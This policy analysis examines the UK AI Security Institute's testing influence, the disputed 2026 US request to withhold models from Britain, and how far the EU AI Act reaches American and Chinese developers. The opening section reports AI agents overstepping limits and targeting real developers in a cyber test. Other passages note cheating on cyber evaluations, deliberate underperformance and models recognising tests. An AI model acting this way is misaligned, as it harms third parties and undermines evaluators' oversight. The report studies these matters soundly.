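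The 21% is not a good estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public and later agents found and used them. Flaws in the test also caused some of the misbehaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits, and the researchers hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people. These flaws don't explain all of the misbehaviour, because some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

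UK AISI had some warning that its test environments needed attention. In April it reported that an agent inside one of them had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. On 21 July, four days before the unsanctioned activity began, it reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

The clearest changes after the incident were to UK AISI's own methods. It began adding tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. Anthropic said it planned to study the transcripts, and in October UK AISI published its own analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. These steps may eventually lead to better training, but none of them changed a model or its release.

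The incident could increase or reduce UK AISI's influence. The institute published a detailed account of an embarrassing failure, which makes its other findings easier to believe. But a developer might now hesitate to give it a powerful model with the filters switched off.

### Does sharing test software bring a say over standards?

UK AISI can also affect how other people test models. In 2024 it released Inspect, a free, open-source framework that handles the mechanics of running evaluations, such as sending prompts to a model, giving an agent its tools and marking the answers.

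Governments, companies and academics around the world use Inspect and related tools, according to Beaumont. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the users include several other national safety institutes and independent evaluators in the United States.

Inspect gives Britain less control than the number of users might suggest. A foreign institute that runs all its tests in Inspect still chooses which dangers to test for, which scores are alarming and how to respond to them. Because the software is open source, the institute can also change the code. Britain could stop maintaining Inspect, but it couldn't take away existing copies.

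Inspect may still spread some British ideas. Testers who use the same framework can easily rerun one another's work, and UK AISI has released dozens of ready-made evaluations for it. A small institute may well start with those rather than write its own, and so adopt British researchers' judgement about what to measure. A regulator requiring one of these tests, or a developer tying a release decision to the result, would be good evidence of influence, whereas download figures would show only that the software is useful.

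Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Inspect could become the industry standard if the government keeps supporting it. They expect this to lower costs for new testing firms and give British ones an advantage, because their staff would already know the tools. In October 2026 UK AISI published its views on the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need. That is a more direct attempt to influence standards than giving away software, but it is too recent to judge.

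### Secrecy, time and goodwill

According to techUK (2024), UK AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential so that developers can't game the tests, and it withholds results that are commercially sensitive or could harm national security. Some secrecy is sensible, because a published jailbreak would help criminals until the developer fixed it, and companies would share less if they expected what they shared to appear in the news. But secrecy makes influence very hard to measure, because outsiders can't distinguish a serious warning that a developer ignored from a test that found nothing.

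The institute has become more open. Raconteur once counted only two detailed evaluations among the institute's publications, but in 2026 the institute published findings about Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra by name. It could probably publish more without helping attackers, such as how many serious flaws it had reported to each developer, how many the developer had fixed and how long that took.

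A more basic limit is that UK AISI cannot block a release. It is not a regulator, and it has described its work as a "supplementary layer of oversight". Lacking this power may have helped it get access, since a company has less reason to hide things from a tester that can't stop its product. But it also means the developer can ignore a finding that would be expensive to act on.

A tester that gets a model only after its release can still find problems, but it is too late for the developer to change the safeguards before launch, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* noted. UK AISI and OpenAI partly avoided this problem in 2025 by working on safeguards continuously instead of around a single launch. OpenAI and Anthropic both said that longer collaborations were more productive than one-off tests, but such collaborations also make the institute more dependent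 on staying on good terms with the companies.

Another problem is that models may recognise a test. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that during the July incident, one agent reasoned that it was probably dealing with the real GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It then seems to have concluded that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. UK AISI says in its technical paper, which Willison quotes, that it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

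Whether a model recognises a test matters more for some tests than for others. If a jailbreak gets dangerous information out of a model, the safeguard has failed either way. Good behaviour is weaker evidence, and the Astra system card warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. UK AISI also found that some models could deliberately underperform when researchers asked them to, so a low score on a dangerous task is not always reassuring.

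Finally, dependence on goodwill could soften UK AISI's criticism, just as company money for its grants could. There is no clear sign of this, and its incident report named the Anthropic and OpenAI models involved. It has also said that it found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, but a company can fairly easily accept a criticism that applies equally to its competitors. Saying before a launch that a particular model wasn't ready would be better evidence of its independence. The institute also depends on the US government's goodwill, since the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to withhold new models from it.

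### What does state backing add?

METR does similar work without government backing. Anthropic lists it alongside UK AISI and US CAISI as an outside evaluator of its models. After Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, it planned an independent review with METR. UK AISI also intended to use METR to review an incident of its own. A private body may be the better choice for such reviews, because the reviewer needs to be independent of governments as well as companies.

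State backing does bring some things that METR would struggle to get. One is secret information. To judge whether a model would help somebody build a weapon, testers need to know what stops people from building one now, and some of that knowledge is highly sensitive. OpenAI and Anthropic both named national security expertise as something government testers had contributed. Another advantage is computing power, since UK AISI has priority access to Britain's public AI supercomputers. A government can also act on its testers' findings, by warning hospitals or proposing a law, even if the developer does nothing.

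US CAISI has all of these advantages in principle, and its government has authority over the leading developers. It was an early partner of OpenAI and Anthropic, and later arranged to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. OpenAI wants the federal government to lead testing of the most advanced systems, with a stronger US CAISI. It made that argument as part of its case for replacing separate state laws with one national set of rules, which would also be easier for OpenAI to follow.

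Yet UK AISI has a better public record on recent models than US CAISI. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent shows that its team could do excellent work, so its small budget is a more likely explanation for the gap than a lack of talent.

State backing probably adds most to tests for biological, chemical and nuclear dangers, where governments hold knowledge that nobody else can legally share. It adds less to tests of how AI agents behave, because METR can design those without secret information. For these tests, access to the model and the testers' skill matter more than who pays the testers.

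## What happens when access to models is refused?

In August 2026 Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. Within weeks, Anthropic released a model that UK AISI could not test, and Politico reported that the White House wanted American developers to keep new models from British testers. In October Narayan announced that UK AISI was testing the latest models. The episode shows how easily Washington can interrupt voluntary testing, though it is much less clear why the interruption ended.

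### The warning in June

The American government had already cut off foreign users once that year, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. The department and the company then negotiated in private for eighteen days, according to the US Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), which criticised the lack of transparency.

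Four days into the suspension, a British minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was one of a handful of organisations that had access to both models before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). There is no sign that this access earned Britain an exemption from it.

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* discusses such controls as a case of "securitisation", in which officials treat an issue as a threat so urgent that a small circle can decide what to do without the usual debate or disclosure. This puts a foreign testing institute at a disadvantage, because it may not know who is deciding or what would change their minds.

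### What happened in September and October

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations | Anthropic |
| Early September | UK AISI tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release | The Cabinet Office and UK AISI's director |
| By 9 September | The Financial Times reports that UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 | UK AISI's director, in a letter |
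| 24 September | Politico reports the White House's request to OpenAI and Anthropic | Two unnamed sources, then an unnamed British official |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed the request | Nobody in the American government, publicly |
| 12 October | Narayan announces tests of new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon | Narayan |

The refusal of access to Mythos 5.1 is the best-established part. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that it was the first time Anthropic had left UK AISI out of pre-release testing. In a letter quoted in the Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. So Anthropic had not singled out Britain, though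 British officials feared a wider "protectionist shift".

Reports of the White House's request rely on unnamed sources. According to Politico, as summarised in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before developers shared the models with partners.

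The request probably happened. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, and the White House didn't deny it. Narayan later said he had spent weeks working with the American government to "retain" access, which suggests it had been under threat.

Nobody has published the request or said when the White House made it. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reported that the request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. That may be true, but Anthropic released the model more than three weeks before Politico's story and has not publicly given the request as its reason. The official also told Politico that this had been American policy "with every new frontier model", which is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's early access to GPT-6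 Astra unless American testers had finished with Astra first.

The Indian Express pointed out that ministers never confirmed that UK AISI had lost access more widely. The word "retain" implies that it hadn't, but Bloomberg and the Telegraph described a reversal. These accounts could mean anything from the institute missing one model to it being unable to get any new models from OpenAI or Anthropic for several weeks. The government's usual secrecy makes it difficult to tell which is right. In January, when a member of Parliament asked which developers had given UK AISI their latest models, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, declined to give a "running commentary". Even the Commons committee responsible for business had trouble questioning the institute. Its chair, Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed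 for almost two months.

The 17-day figure that Cavanaugh and Camilleri use for the interruption is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories, so the real interruption could have been longer or shorter. Narayan's announcement doesn't settle when it ended. The only model he named, Gemini 4 Argon, comes from Google, which was not one of the two companies in the reported request. He did not say that UK AISI had received Mythos 5.1.

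### What restored access?

Diplomacy is the popular explanation, though no American official has publicly confirmed it. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying. Narayan himself credited a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He also mentioned talks at the United Nations. The British clearly did lobby, and the timing fits, but this account comes mostly from the people who would get the credit.

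Another possibility is that the American review finished. The reported request asked developers to wait only until the United States had tested the models. Trump's June order asks for about a month of early access. If the review of Mythos 5.1 took a month and began when Anthropic released the model, it would have ended around 1 October without any British action. This is a guess, because the White House has not published the rules for its reviews. A group of advocacy organisations asked it to do so in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The Telegraph's report of a reversed decision counts against this explanation, though a newspaper could easily describe the end of a temporary hold as a reversal.

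The developers may also have wanted UK AISI back. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it said it was working with the American government to extend access to domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible". In 2024, some developers had told the Centre for Future Generations that they worked with UK AISI because it did the best work, not because it was first. That evidence was anecdotal, but it fits the institute's later record of finding vulnerabilities.

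Neither the companies' preferences nor the institute's usefulness can explain the timing, because both were much the same in September as in October. They could still have mattered indirectly, since a minister asking for access has a better case if the developers agree with him and his testers are good. The White House might have had no reason to listen if UK AISI had been mediocre.

The US government may also have reversed its position for reasons largely unrelated to Britain. On 9 October, two days before the Telegraph's story, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents. A Reuters report in the Business Times, *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, treated this announcement and the change on British testing as signs of a softer American position on AI safety.

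I think the most likely explanation is some mix of lobbying and an American review that would have ended anyway, but the public evidence doesn't show how much each mattered. The next few model releases should make this clearer. If the White House again asks developers to hold models back, the change in October was probably just the end of one review. If UK AISI routinely tests new models at the same time as US CAISI, Britain probably did win a change of policy. That would count as influence on a frontier state, although Washington would have given up very little.

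Narayan was careful not to promise that the arrangement would last. He told reporters that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Who else gets access?

Other countries' institutes have less access to lose. The table below relies on the Centre for Future Generations' 2024 survey for most of them, so some may have gained access since.

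| Body | Known access or work | Legal power to demand access |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Most leading Western models before release, but not Mythos 5.1 at its launch | No |
| EU AI Office | In talks with Anthropic in April 2026; no answer on whether it had received Mythos Preview | Yes |
| Singapore | Had red-teamed a frontier model by 2024 | No |
| Japan | Had promised to evaluate advanced models; was designing tests | No |
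| France | Was developing new tests and a regular evaluation campaign | No |
| Canada, Australia and South Korea | Had joined the network of institutes but published few details | None announced by 2024 |

Narayan's claim in August implies that none of these bodies gets access to nearly every frontier model, but some could still have tested one or two. He also had an obvious interest in making Britain's position sound exceptional.

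Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model to selected partners in April 2026. UK AISI tested it and published an assessment. Politico contacted eight national cyber security agencies elsewhere in Europe, and only Germany's said it was discussing the model with Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, the agency had learned something from those talks about how the model worked but had not been able to test it. That month, an established relationship with the developer did more to secure access than the size of the European market.

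The EU has a legal route to access that Britain lacks. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. These powers became enforceable only in August 2026, after the Mythos Preview episode. They are meant for checking compliance and investigating serious risks, so they don't give the AI Office automatic access to every model before launch.

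They probably would not have helped with Mythos 5.1, because the AI Act covers models that developers put on the European market, and Anthropic had offered this one only to American organisations.

### Should Britain make access a legal duty?

The argument for requiring companies in Britain to grant access is that UK AISI's work shouldn't depend on whether a company chooses to cooperate. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025) argued that UK AISI already had the expertise to be the regulator.

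A legal duty to provide models would also help a company that wanted to cooperate. If the White House informally asked Anthropic to withhold a model from Britain, Anthropic could reply that British law required it to provide the model. At the moment, a developer that refuses Britain loses some goodwill, but it could lose much more by refusing the White House.

The main objection is that Parliament cannot easily compel a company to hand over a model that it keeps in California. An American legal order, like the one in June, would leave the company unable to obey both governments, and it would presumably obey its own. If the duty applied only to models on sale in Britain, it would not cover a case like Mythos 5.1. If it applied to every frontier model in the world, Britain could enforce it only through the developer's British staff and sales, which the developer might prefer to reduce. So a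 company could plausibly comply with the duty despite an American request, but not despite an American order.

Requiring access by law could also damage the relationship that makes the testing good. UK AISI's best work has involved weekly meetings and versions of models with their safeguards removed. A law can require a company to provide a model, but it is hard to write one that makes its engineers helpful. The Centre for Future Generations raised this concern about Labour's plans in 2024, but it also thought binding rules could stop companies backing out of voluntary promises. That second point looks stronger after September 2026, although the White House, and not only the companies, was at least partly responsible for the problem.

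British governments have so far preferred the voluntary system. In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether ministers planned to give the institute statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark replied, under the heading *AI Security Institute*, that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. That October another member asked about making testing before release compulsory, and Narayan (2025) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* by describing the institute's voluntary work with developers.

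His tone has since changed. On 23 September 2026, the day before Politico's story, Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In his October speech he promised to legislate "wherever necessary". In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said the speech contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

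By mid-November, several proposals were before Parliament or under discussion, but none of them would clearly give UK AISI a right to test models:

- **Alex Sobel's bill.** The Labour MP's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would ban systems capable of overriding human authorities and seriously damaging British security, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). It would also monitor and restrict the resources that could help build them. ControlAI drafted it. Its second reading was due on 13 November, but it lacked government support, and such bills rarely become law.
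- **The "kill switch" amendments.** Members of the House of Lords wanted to add emergency powers to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, so that a minister could order the shutdown of a data centre or AI system. The government rejected the idea, arguing that people could still develop or misuse the systems elsewhere.
- **Incident reporting.** The government was considering whether to use the same bill to make organisations report serious AI incidents and near misses. Polo warned that this might apply only to the hospitals and utilities that suffer an incident, and not to the developers.
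- **A general AI bill.** Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, but the government had not introduced it.

### Could Britain bargain for access instead?

A government could refuse to buy a developer's models, or to let the developer sell them in the country, unless UK AISI gets to test them first. A purchasing rule would be easier to introduce than a general legal duty, because a customer can set its own terms.

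The British state increasingly needs these models. In two pilots, frontier AI helped the government find and deal with more than a thousand vulnerabilities in its own systems. If ministers stopped buying from a developer that withheld its newest model, they could lose a tool that protects hospitals from attackers who also use AI. Blocking sales to everyone would be a bigger threat, but it would immediately hurt British companies and invite the American retaliation that Leicht warns about. A narrower rule, covering only systems that run critical infrastructure, would be more believable but would give Britain less bargaining power, since those sales must be a small part of any developer's income.

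A treaty would deal with Washington directly. Burnham wants a "single set of global principles and standards" for AI, but Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". An agreement between just the UK and the US seems more realistic. It could guarantee that UK AISI receives American models within a fixed time, or let UK AISI staff join the American review so that they don't have to wait. UK AISI and US CAISI have tested models together before.

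But the United States would probably insist on an exception for national security, the reason it reportedly gave in September. An agreement with that exception might have changed nothing. Joining the American review would also fit poorly with Burnham's hope that other countries will see Britain as an "honest broker".

### What can an institute do without special access?

UK AISI can still test open models, as it has with several Chinese ones, and can test closed models after release as an ordinary customer. A change of policy in Washington wouldn't stop this work, except where a developer doesn't sell the model in Britain.

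Open models are four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so an institute that studied only open models might learn about a dangerous ability months after people with access to closed models had begun using it. Testing closed models as an ordinary customer would avoid this delay, but the safeguards would stay on.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UK AISI to put more effort into work that doesn't depend on early access. They suggest that it help build Britain's assurance industry, partly by setting requirements for checks on critical infrastructure. An accreditation body could then certify companies that meet those requirements. They cite a government estimate that the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, up from a little over £1 billion, but the estimate assumes ministers make the right interventions. They also suggest researching how to identify AI agents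 and trace what those agents do.

This would make the institute harder to shut out, and probably more useful at home. It would also move the institute further from developers' decisions before a release, where the evidence that it has changed anything is strongest.

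## Do rules written elsewhere reach developers in the US and China?

Britain tests models by invitation, whereas the EU AI Act is binding on developers, and the EU can fine those that break it. The Act is therefore the best test of whether a bloc without a frontier developer can change how American and Chinese companies behave. So far its effect looks modest. Most of the leading American developers have agreed to follow the EU's code of practice, but they can meet many of its requirements with documents they prepare only for Europe. Other legislatures have copied few of the Act's rules on frontier models.

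### How EU rules spread

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the Brussels effect in 2012. The effect is de facto when companies apply an EU rule everywhere, and de jure when other legislatures copy it. The GDPR had both effects. Companies rebuilt their systems for storing data and asking for consent, and then had little reason to keep weaker systems elsewhere. Many legislatures also adopted large parts of the law.

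Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* distinguishes both effects from the Act's legal reach. The Act covers foreign companies that sell AI in the EU, so OpenAI has to obey it when serving a customer in Germany. In that case, the EU is just regulating its own market. The de facto effect begins only if the Act also changes how OpenAI treats a customer in Texas.

Bradford gives five conditions for the de facto effect, which *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* applies to AI:

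1. The EU market is too valuable for companies to give up.
2. The EU has the capacity to write rules and enforce them.
3. The rules are strict enough that a product meeting them will probably satisfy other countries too.
4. Demand is inelastic, meaning that regulation doesn't much change how much of the product people buy.
5. The product is non-divisible, meaning that a company can't easily make one version for Europe and another for everyone else.

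### Do frontier models meet the conditions?

Siegmann and Anderljung made the first detailed forecast in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They tentatively expected both effects for parts of the Act, and thought the de facto effect was especially likely for large American technology companies with "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

Their report came out three months before ChatGPT, when the draft Act mostly regulated particular uses of AI. Legislators added most of the rules for general-purpose models later. The EU has also postponed the duties on high-risk systems until at least December 2027, so nobody can yet check the forecast properly. Brookings' *The limited global impact of the EU AI Act* was more sceptical from the start, predicting that the Act would affect companies around the world but have only a limited Brussels effect.

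For frontier models, the first condition mostly holds, because the EU has about 450 million fairly rich consumers. The third mostly holds too, because the Act covers more models than California's law. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

The second condition is less certain. The EU AI Office has strong legal powers, but M. V. Iradukunda of the ILINA Program, an African AI safety organisation, argued in October 2025 that the office lacks the resources to do its job. If so, the developers might end up deciding what counts as compliance.

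The fourth is harder to judge. European companies will probably keep buying the best models even if regulation makes them more expensive. But a developer can avoid the Act by keeping a model out of Europe, as Anthropic at first did with Mythos 5.1. In 2024 Meta withheld image-and-text models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation.

That leaves divisibility, which depends on what the rules require a developer to do.

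### What the EU asks of frontier developers

*An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2026) explains that the AI Act is modelled on European product safety law. The Act sorts AI systems into tiers by risk and has separate rules for general-purpose models.

Those rules have two levels, according to the think tank interface. Developers must document their models unless the models are free and open-source. If a model has systemic risk, its developer must document it even if it is open-source, and must also test it, including by attacking it, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. A developer can try to persuade the Commission that its model is safe despite being over the computing threshold.

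The Act describes these duties in general terms, and the Code of Practice fills in the details. Independent experts drafted it with nearly 1,000 participants, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, according to National Law Review's *EU's Voluntary GPAI Code*. A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to assess at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer must keep adding safeguards and reassessing the model until the risk is acceptable.

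OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral signed the Code that summer. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

The Code contains the most detailed rules, but they bind only the companies that choose to sign it. Companies that refuse, as Meta did, must still follow the Act, as Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes, and The Decoder adds that they must work out for themselves how to comply. The Code's legal weight is uncertain. The OECD describes compliance with it as creating a "presumption of conformity", which would mean that regulators assume a signatory is obeying the Act. Schwab and colleagues disagree. On their reading, a developer can use the Code as evidence of compliance, but only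 formal European standards create the presumption, and no such standard exists yet for general-purpose models.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Commission can test models, request information, require changes, and restrict a model on the European market or withdraw it. Fines go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, 3% is €600 million.

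The Commission has had these powers for only a few months, and big GDPR cases took years. Even an energetic regulator would probably not have completed a major case by now, so it is too early to tell from the Commission's record how tough it will be.

### Can a developer comply only in Europe?

A developer has a financial reason to apply an EU rule worldwide if doing so costs less than keeping a separate European version. The cost of applying it elsewhere includes lost sales as well as extra work. This comparison gives different results for the two duties below.

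The Code's transparency chapter includes a form on which developers record how they built a model and what it can do. A company can fill in the form for Europe and give a customer in Texas only what American law requires. Keeping two sets of documents costs very little compared with training a frontier model.

According to Schwab and colleagues, Joel Christoph argued in April 2026 that the GDPR spread because companies had to rebuild expensive infrastructure to comply. With AI, the expensive part is the model, which can stay the same everywhere while the paperwork varies. Christoph therefore doubts that the EU's AI Act will spread as the GDPR did, though he makes an exception for frontier models if the EU's safety rules eventually require changes to the model itself.

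**Making a model less dangerous.** Suppose a developer finds that its model gives too much help with biological weapons, and the only adequate solution is to retrain it. If it retrained only the European version, it would have two models to test, run and update. Say that costs $30 million a year, and that selling the safer model everywhere would lose $5 million in sales outside Europe. The developer would sell the safer one everywhere. But if retraining also made the model much worse at programming and the lost sales came to $500 million, it would keep two versions or leave Europe. (These figures are invented.)

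Iradukunda thinks the Code mostly creates duties of this second kind. On this view, its safety measures apply to the model and not to the products built on it, so signatories will treat the Code as a minimum worldwide to avoid the cost of making different models for different markets.

This seems right about retraining but too strong as a general claim. Many of the most important safeguards, including the filters and monitors that UK AISI attacked at OpenAI and Anthropic, are separate from the model, so a company could make them stricter for European users. It might still prefer one standard, because a criminal could get round a regional filter by pretending to be somewhere else.

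Developers also can't fully confine the effects of testing to Europe. A developer can send its test report only to the AI Office in Brussels, but if the test reveals a dangerous ability, the company will know about it when deciding what to release in America. A European duty to test may therefore affect a model worldwide. This would count as influence only if the developer would not have run the test anyway, and OpenAI and Anthropic were already testing for weapons and cyber risks before the Code existed.

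In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) also thinks the EU can affect whether it is easier for a developer to write its safety report for Europe alone or in a form that other regulators could accept. Clear guidance would encourage the second. Without it, companies will build their own European procedures, which will be expensive to unify later. The law firm Slaughter and May found that many of the issues most important to AI providers were still unclear, which suggests that the lack of clear guidance is already a problem.

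### Have developers changed what they do?

In September 2025, two months after the EU published the Code, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the document that sets out how it handles severe risks. Google had signed the Code, which lists manipulation as one of four dangers. The framework covers Google's models generally, so this looks like the de facto effect. But the company had been studying manipulation for some time, so its concern did not start with the Code. A record of its reasons for the change would be much better evidence than the timing.

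OpenAI would be a harder test. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, saying it would handle the problem in other ways. It then signed the EU's Code, which lists manipulation as a risk. If OpenAI restored the risk to its public framework because of the Code, a European rule would have reversed the company's decision. If it assessed manipulation only in a report for the AI Office, that would support Christoph's view.

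The bigger problem for claims of influence is that the Code is partly based on what developers were already doing. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy linking safeguards to dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google had their own versions by mid-2024. These companies can therefore largely meet the Code's provision on safety frameworks by continuing with their existing policies.

Still, a company can abandon a voluntary policy when competition gets tougher, and the Act makes that harder. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought the safety chapter might indicate which practices will shape expectations worldwide. The Code may therefore do more to stop developers from lowering their standards than to raise them, although it is hard to tell when a developer has kept a standard it would otherwise have dropped.

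The EU probably has less influence on Chinese developers. Several publish their models' weights, and the Commission can't recall copies that people already have. A fine based on turnover is also less of a threat to a company with few assets or customers in Europe, since the Commission might struggle to collect it. China also has its own 2025 requirements for labelling AI-made content, which Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* treats as separate from the European approach. A Chinese company that labels its content is much more likely to be following Chinese law than EU law.

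### What have other middle powers put into law?

The de jure effect depends on other legislatures. The most detailed evidence on what they have done comes from an August 2026 study by Schwab and colleagues of twenty middle-power jurisdictions, including the EU. The study excludes the United States and China, and all rules on defence and national security.

Between 8 June and 30 July, five researchers searched official sources for four kinds of rule:

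- duties to assess large-scale risks
- duties to test models or check claims about them
- bans on particular uses or abilities, and ways to detect violations
- duties to report serious incidents

They recorded each relevant section of a law, code, guideline, strategy or bill as a "provision", and also recorded searches that found nothing. Anthropic's Claude helped extract about 80% of the records, and a researcher checked each of these against the original text. Outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

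The result was 382 provisions in 101 documents. Only 85 of the provisions (22%) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil has 18, together more than half. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own.

The numbers are even smaller for testing. Of 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, six are binding, and only two of those apply to the company that built the model. One is in the EU AI Act and the other is Article 30 of South Korea's AI law. According to the paper's summary, no jurisdiction outside the EU puts a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but this conflicts with the South Korean provision in its detailed findings. The safest conclusion is that at most one jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty.

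Elsewhere, governments mostly regulate the organisations that use AI, such as banks, courts and public agencies, so most middle-power rules don't try to reach frontier developers at all. Schwab and colleagues point out that Leicht, who criticises outside pressure on developers, recommends a similar approach.

These counts are good evidence of what the law says, but they don't measure influence well. None of Britain's twelve binding provisions applies to model developers, yet UK AISI's testing contributed to Anthropic's decision to redesign a safeguard. Japan has no binding provisions, but an expert told Schwab's team that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". Another expert said that chatbots on commercial websites in Chile began identifying themselves as AI after the consumer agency recommended it.

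A count can also exaggerate influence. If a country copied the AI Act word for word and never enforced it, its total would rise even though developers changed nothing. The categories also favour the EU, because the researchers built them partly from the AI Act. And the text of a provision doesn't show where its drafters got the idea.

### Did other legislatures copy the EU?

Two legislatures can pass similar laws because one copied the other, because both had the same worry, or because both borrowed from a third source. Shared wording or an unusual shared design is the best sign of copying. A general resemblance, such as both laws requiring companies to report accidents, is much weaker evidence.

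| Law or bill | Status | Similar to the EU Act | Different from the EU Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Framework Act | In force since January 2026 | Computing threshold, and a power to designate models | Threshold ten times higher, and no system for reporting serious incidents |
| Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 | Not passed | Risk tiers and duties on providers | Leaves some deadlines to other regulators |
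| Chile's AI bill | Stalled | Text closely modelled on the Act, according to an expert | – |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Its own definitions of harm, and a higher threshold |

**South Korea** has the law in force most similar to the EU's. In Schwab and colleagues' sample, only the EU and South Korea bring models under the law through both a capability threshold and official designation. This combination is unusual enough to suggest that Korean drafters looked at the European design, and South Korea passed its law a few months after the EU's came into force.

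But South Korea's law doesn't follow the EU's closely. In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. South Korea's extra duties apply only if a model exceeds 10^26 operations, is state of the art and meets a severity test. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore face the EU's extra duties but not South Korea's. The Korean law also doesn't name catastrophic dangers such as biological weapons. Völkerrechtsblog describes the law as a distinct approach. The EU may have supplied part of its structure, but the resemblance is too loose to show that South Korea wouldn't have regulated developers without the EU's example.

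**Brazil's** main bill is closer to the EU's approach. Like the AI Act, it would ban some uses of AI and put stricter duties on high-risk ones. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* named Brazil and Canada as the only countries it had found drafting similar frameworks, though it also said two laws in Peru echoed the AI Act. Canada's bill died when Parliament was suspended in January 2025, and Brazil's has been before Congress since 2023.

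Brazil's existing binding rules on AI concern courts, elections and criminal law, and none of them requires OpenAI or Google to test a model. One makes courts report problems with generative AI within 72 hours, the same deadline that the EU's GDPR sets for reporting data breaches. Brazil may have borrowed the deadline from the GDPR, but the match alone is weak evidence of that.

**Chile** offers the most direct evidence of copying, and also shows why copying may not be enough. An expert told Schwab's team that the Chilean government had modelled its text closely on the AI Act. Universities, companies and civil society groups all opposed the text at public hearings, and the government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it.

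California matters most to frontier developers because many of them are based there. Its Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, as the EU's Code does in a different form. The bill became law less than three months after the EU published the Code, but the timing alone is not enough to establish that the EU influenced it.

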